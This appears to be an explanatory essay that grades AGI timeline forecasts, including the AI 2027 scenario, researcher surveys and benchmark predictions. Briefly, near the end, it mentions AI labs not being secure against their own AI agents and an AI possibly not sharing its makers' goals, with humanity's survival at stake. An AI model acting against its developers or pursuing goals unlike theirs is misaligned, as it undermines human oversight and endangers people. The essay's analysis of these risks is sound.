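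Since 2020, though, forecast dates have mostly moved closer. Sarma and colleagues report that in one series of surveys, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in about a year. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, but would have stayed at about 38 if the date had moved back a year with each passing year. The researchers' date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer.

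Some serious errors have also made timelines too long. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* quotes Scott Alexander's explanation of why Cotra's 2020 model gave dates that now look late. The model assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. After five years, a given amount of computing power does 3.7 times as much work at 30% annual growth, and 243 times as much at 200%, which means tripling every year.

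Past failures are a weak guide to when a run of failures will end. A person who says every January that AGI won't arrive this year will be right every year except one. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, but neither group beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would do badly in the year AGI arrived.

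One worry is that short timelines will look like a false alarm and damage public trust if 2027 turns out to be ordinary. One critic of *AI 2027* feared that it would exhaust people who had lived in a state of emergency, and that it would be "crying wolf". The critic thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, so by 2028 they would either have forgotten the scenario or be using it to dismiss later warnings, including better-founded ones.

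Another participant replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027 was far higher than most people assumed, so people needed to think it through. This participant's own median was 2030 to 2032, and they would still feel they had only a few years left if 2028 arrived safely. The critic's point was that most people don't think in probabilities, though the advice is sensible for those who do. Skeptics had already claimed victory in November 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his dates back by about two years.

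A quiet 2027 would be less of a surprise to the forecasters than to people who know only the title. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an Automated Coder (AC), assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
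| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Even Kokotajlo thought there was a nearly 50% chance that 2027 would end without an AC. The group's November forecasts gave shorter timelines, so that outcome would now be stronger evidence against its forecasts.

Some safety advocates would rather not argue from timelines at all. One campaigner for a pause on AI development said that the danger had been high and close enough to act on for years, and that a good plan shouldn't depend on the latest forecast. The campaigner thought that people discuss timelines because it feels like a game, and that this leads them to make bad decisions, such as giving up a project that would be most useful in 2029 to look for a faster but worse one. The campaigner also thought that discussing timelines makes newcomers panic and lets skeptics quibble with the date instead of facing the evidence.

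Another advocate disagreed, saying that most people, including many in government, don't yet believe very powerful AI could arrive within a decade, and that timeline models have persuaded some of them to pay attention. A specific forecast can also calm people, because the models sometimes give later dates than people hear at AI companies and San Francisco parties. Both agreed that people plan too much around a single median year.

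The campaigner has the stronger case on policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives, but some choices depend on the date. For example, a ten-year research program is a poor response to a danger expected in three years. As a compromise, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments prepare for early AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments could also decide in advance what would make them reassess, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, so that their plans don't lose credibility when a particular year passes.

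### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
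| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
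| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that forecasts by superforecasters and the public had been the slowest, and that experts' forecasts had been better but still too slow. The largest error was in mathematics, where the researchers' median was about 28 years too late and Todd himself had given the milestone only a 7% chance of being reached by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

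Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he read test scores too literally. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so low scores can make progress look slower than it is.

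These misses shouldn't count as six separate failures, since the same burst of progress caused most of them. Most of the forecasters who doubted that AI would quickly transform the economy, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

"Almost everyone" is also an exaggeration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other median forecasts were also close, but respondents underestimated the result on one cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. On a popular coding test, they expected 88% and the result was 81%.

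Todd's review found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. They look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which covers the most prominent public predictions. By September, one of its five settled predictions had come true. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had each made one of the four that failed.

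The two scores differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, and it wasn't. By June 2026, he was saying that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. His prediction is a miss by the Ledger's test but may be a short delay by Todd's. Greenblatt thought people could learn little from the prediction either way, because Anthropic's staff reported being only 20–40% faster even though AI probably already wrote most of their code.

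If a six-month prediction takes up to three times as long as expected to come true, it is late by at most a year, but the same slippage delays a longer prediction by more. If it applied to the two years between Anthropic's statement and early 2027, powerful AI could arrive as late as 2031.

Todd has a stake in this result. Many people accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article, and he now writes a newsletter about AGI. He publishes his own misses, but in both clear cases he predicted slower progress than occurred, so admitting them doesn't weaken his argument that AI is moving fast.

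### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the scenario the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, so on that measure reality moved at about a third of the predicted speed. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

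The overall score depends on how the graders combine such results. In the first grading, in February 2026, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors, who were grading their own scenario, thought computing power was less informative than AI's abilities, so they averaged by category instead, which lowered the score to 58–66%.

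The grade also depends on which forecast is treated as the scenario's prediction. AI's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' original model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken curve they had shared on X. Readers who remembered the curve would therefore think progress was well behind schedule, even though it was on time according to the model.

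In August the group put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the increase since February came from changes in grading, because the graders had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and begun grading AI's effect on research separately for public and unreleased models. They estimated that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%.

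They found clearer misses in the plot. In the story, China's government merges its AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The fictional OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas in February the real leaders were within about two months of one another. The group also didn't think OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the story's level of security, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents. The biggest numerical miss was public concern about AI, as measured by Gallup, though the group wondered if it had chosen a poor measure.

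People who grade their own forecasts have an incentive to grade them generously. The authors published their data and their mistakes, which helps others check their grades. Someone with no connection to them runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which uses AI agents to collect evidence and has a human approve every change of verdict. The tracker isn't fully independent, because its maker also compares its verdicts with the AI Futures Project's grades.

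Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which also predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was the prediction that open-source models would fade. The grader states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

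### Why a good score doesn't settle the date

A scenario's early success is strong evidence for it only if its critics expected something else. When *AI 2027* came out, one skeptical reader found most of its account of 2025 and 2026 plausible. He or she began to disagree at the start of 2027, when the AI in the story becomes almost as good as the best human research engineers. Its authors had also said that the story became more speculative after 2026. If a believer gave the events of 2026 an 80% chance and this reader gave them 60%, someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the believer only slightly more, by 57% to 43%.

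Benchmark results have the same weakness. Someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still have long timelines if they think the tests have little to do with running a laboratory or a business. High scores don't count against that view, so to change their mind they would have to see AI doing the work itself.

The graders also can't simply extrapolate from the pace so far. In February, the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the arrival of superintelligence in the story from mid-2029 to mid-2030. If AI speeds up its own development more than they assume, superintelligence would come sooner. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had all seen the August grades, but their dates for a 90% chance of an AC still spanned 40 years.

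The most important predictions are the hardest to grade early. A commenter on the February results noted that anyone can look up revenue or a test score, but nobody can grade a claim that an AI shares its makers' goals until something goes wrong. In *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on whether the AI shares those goals.
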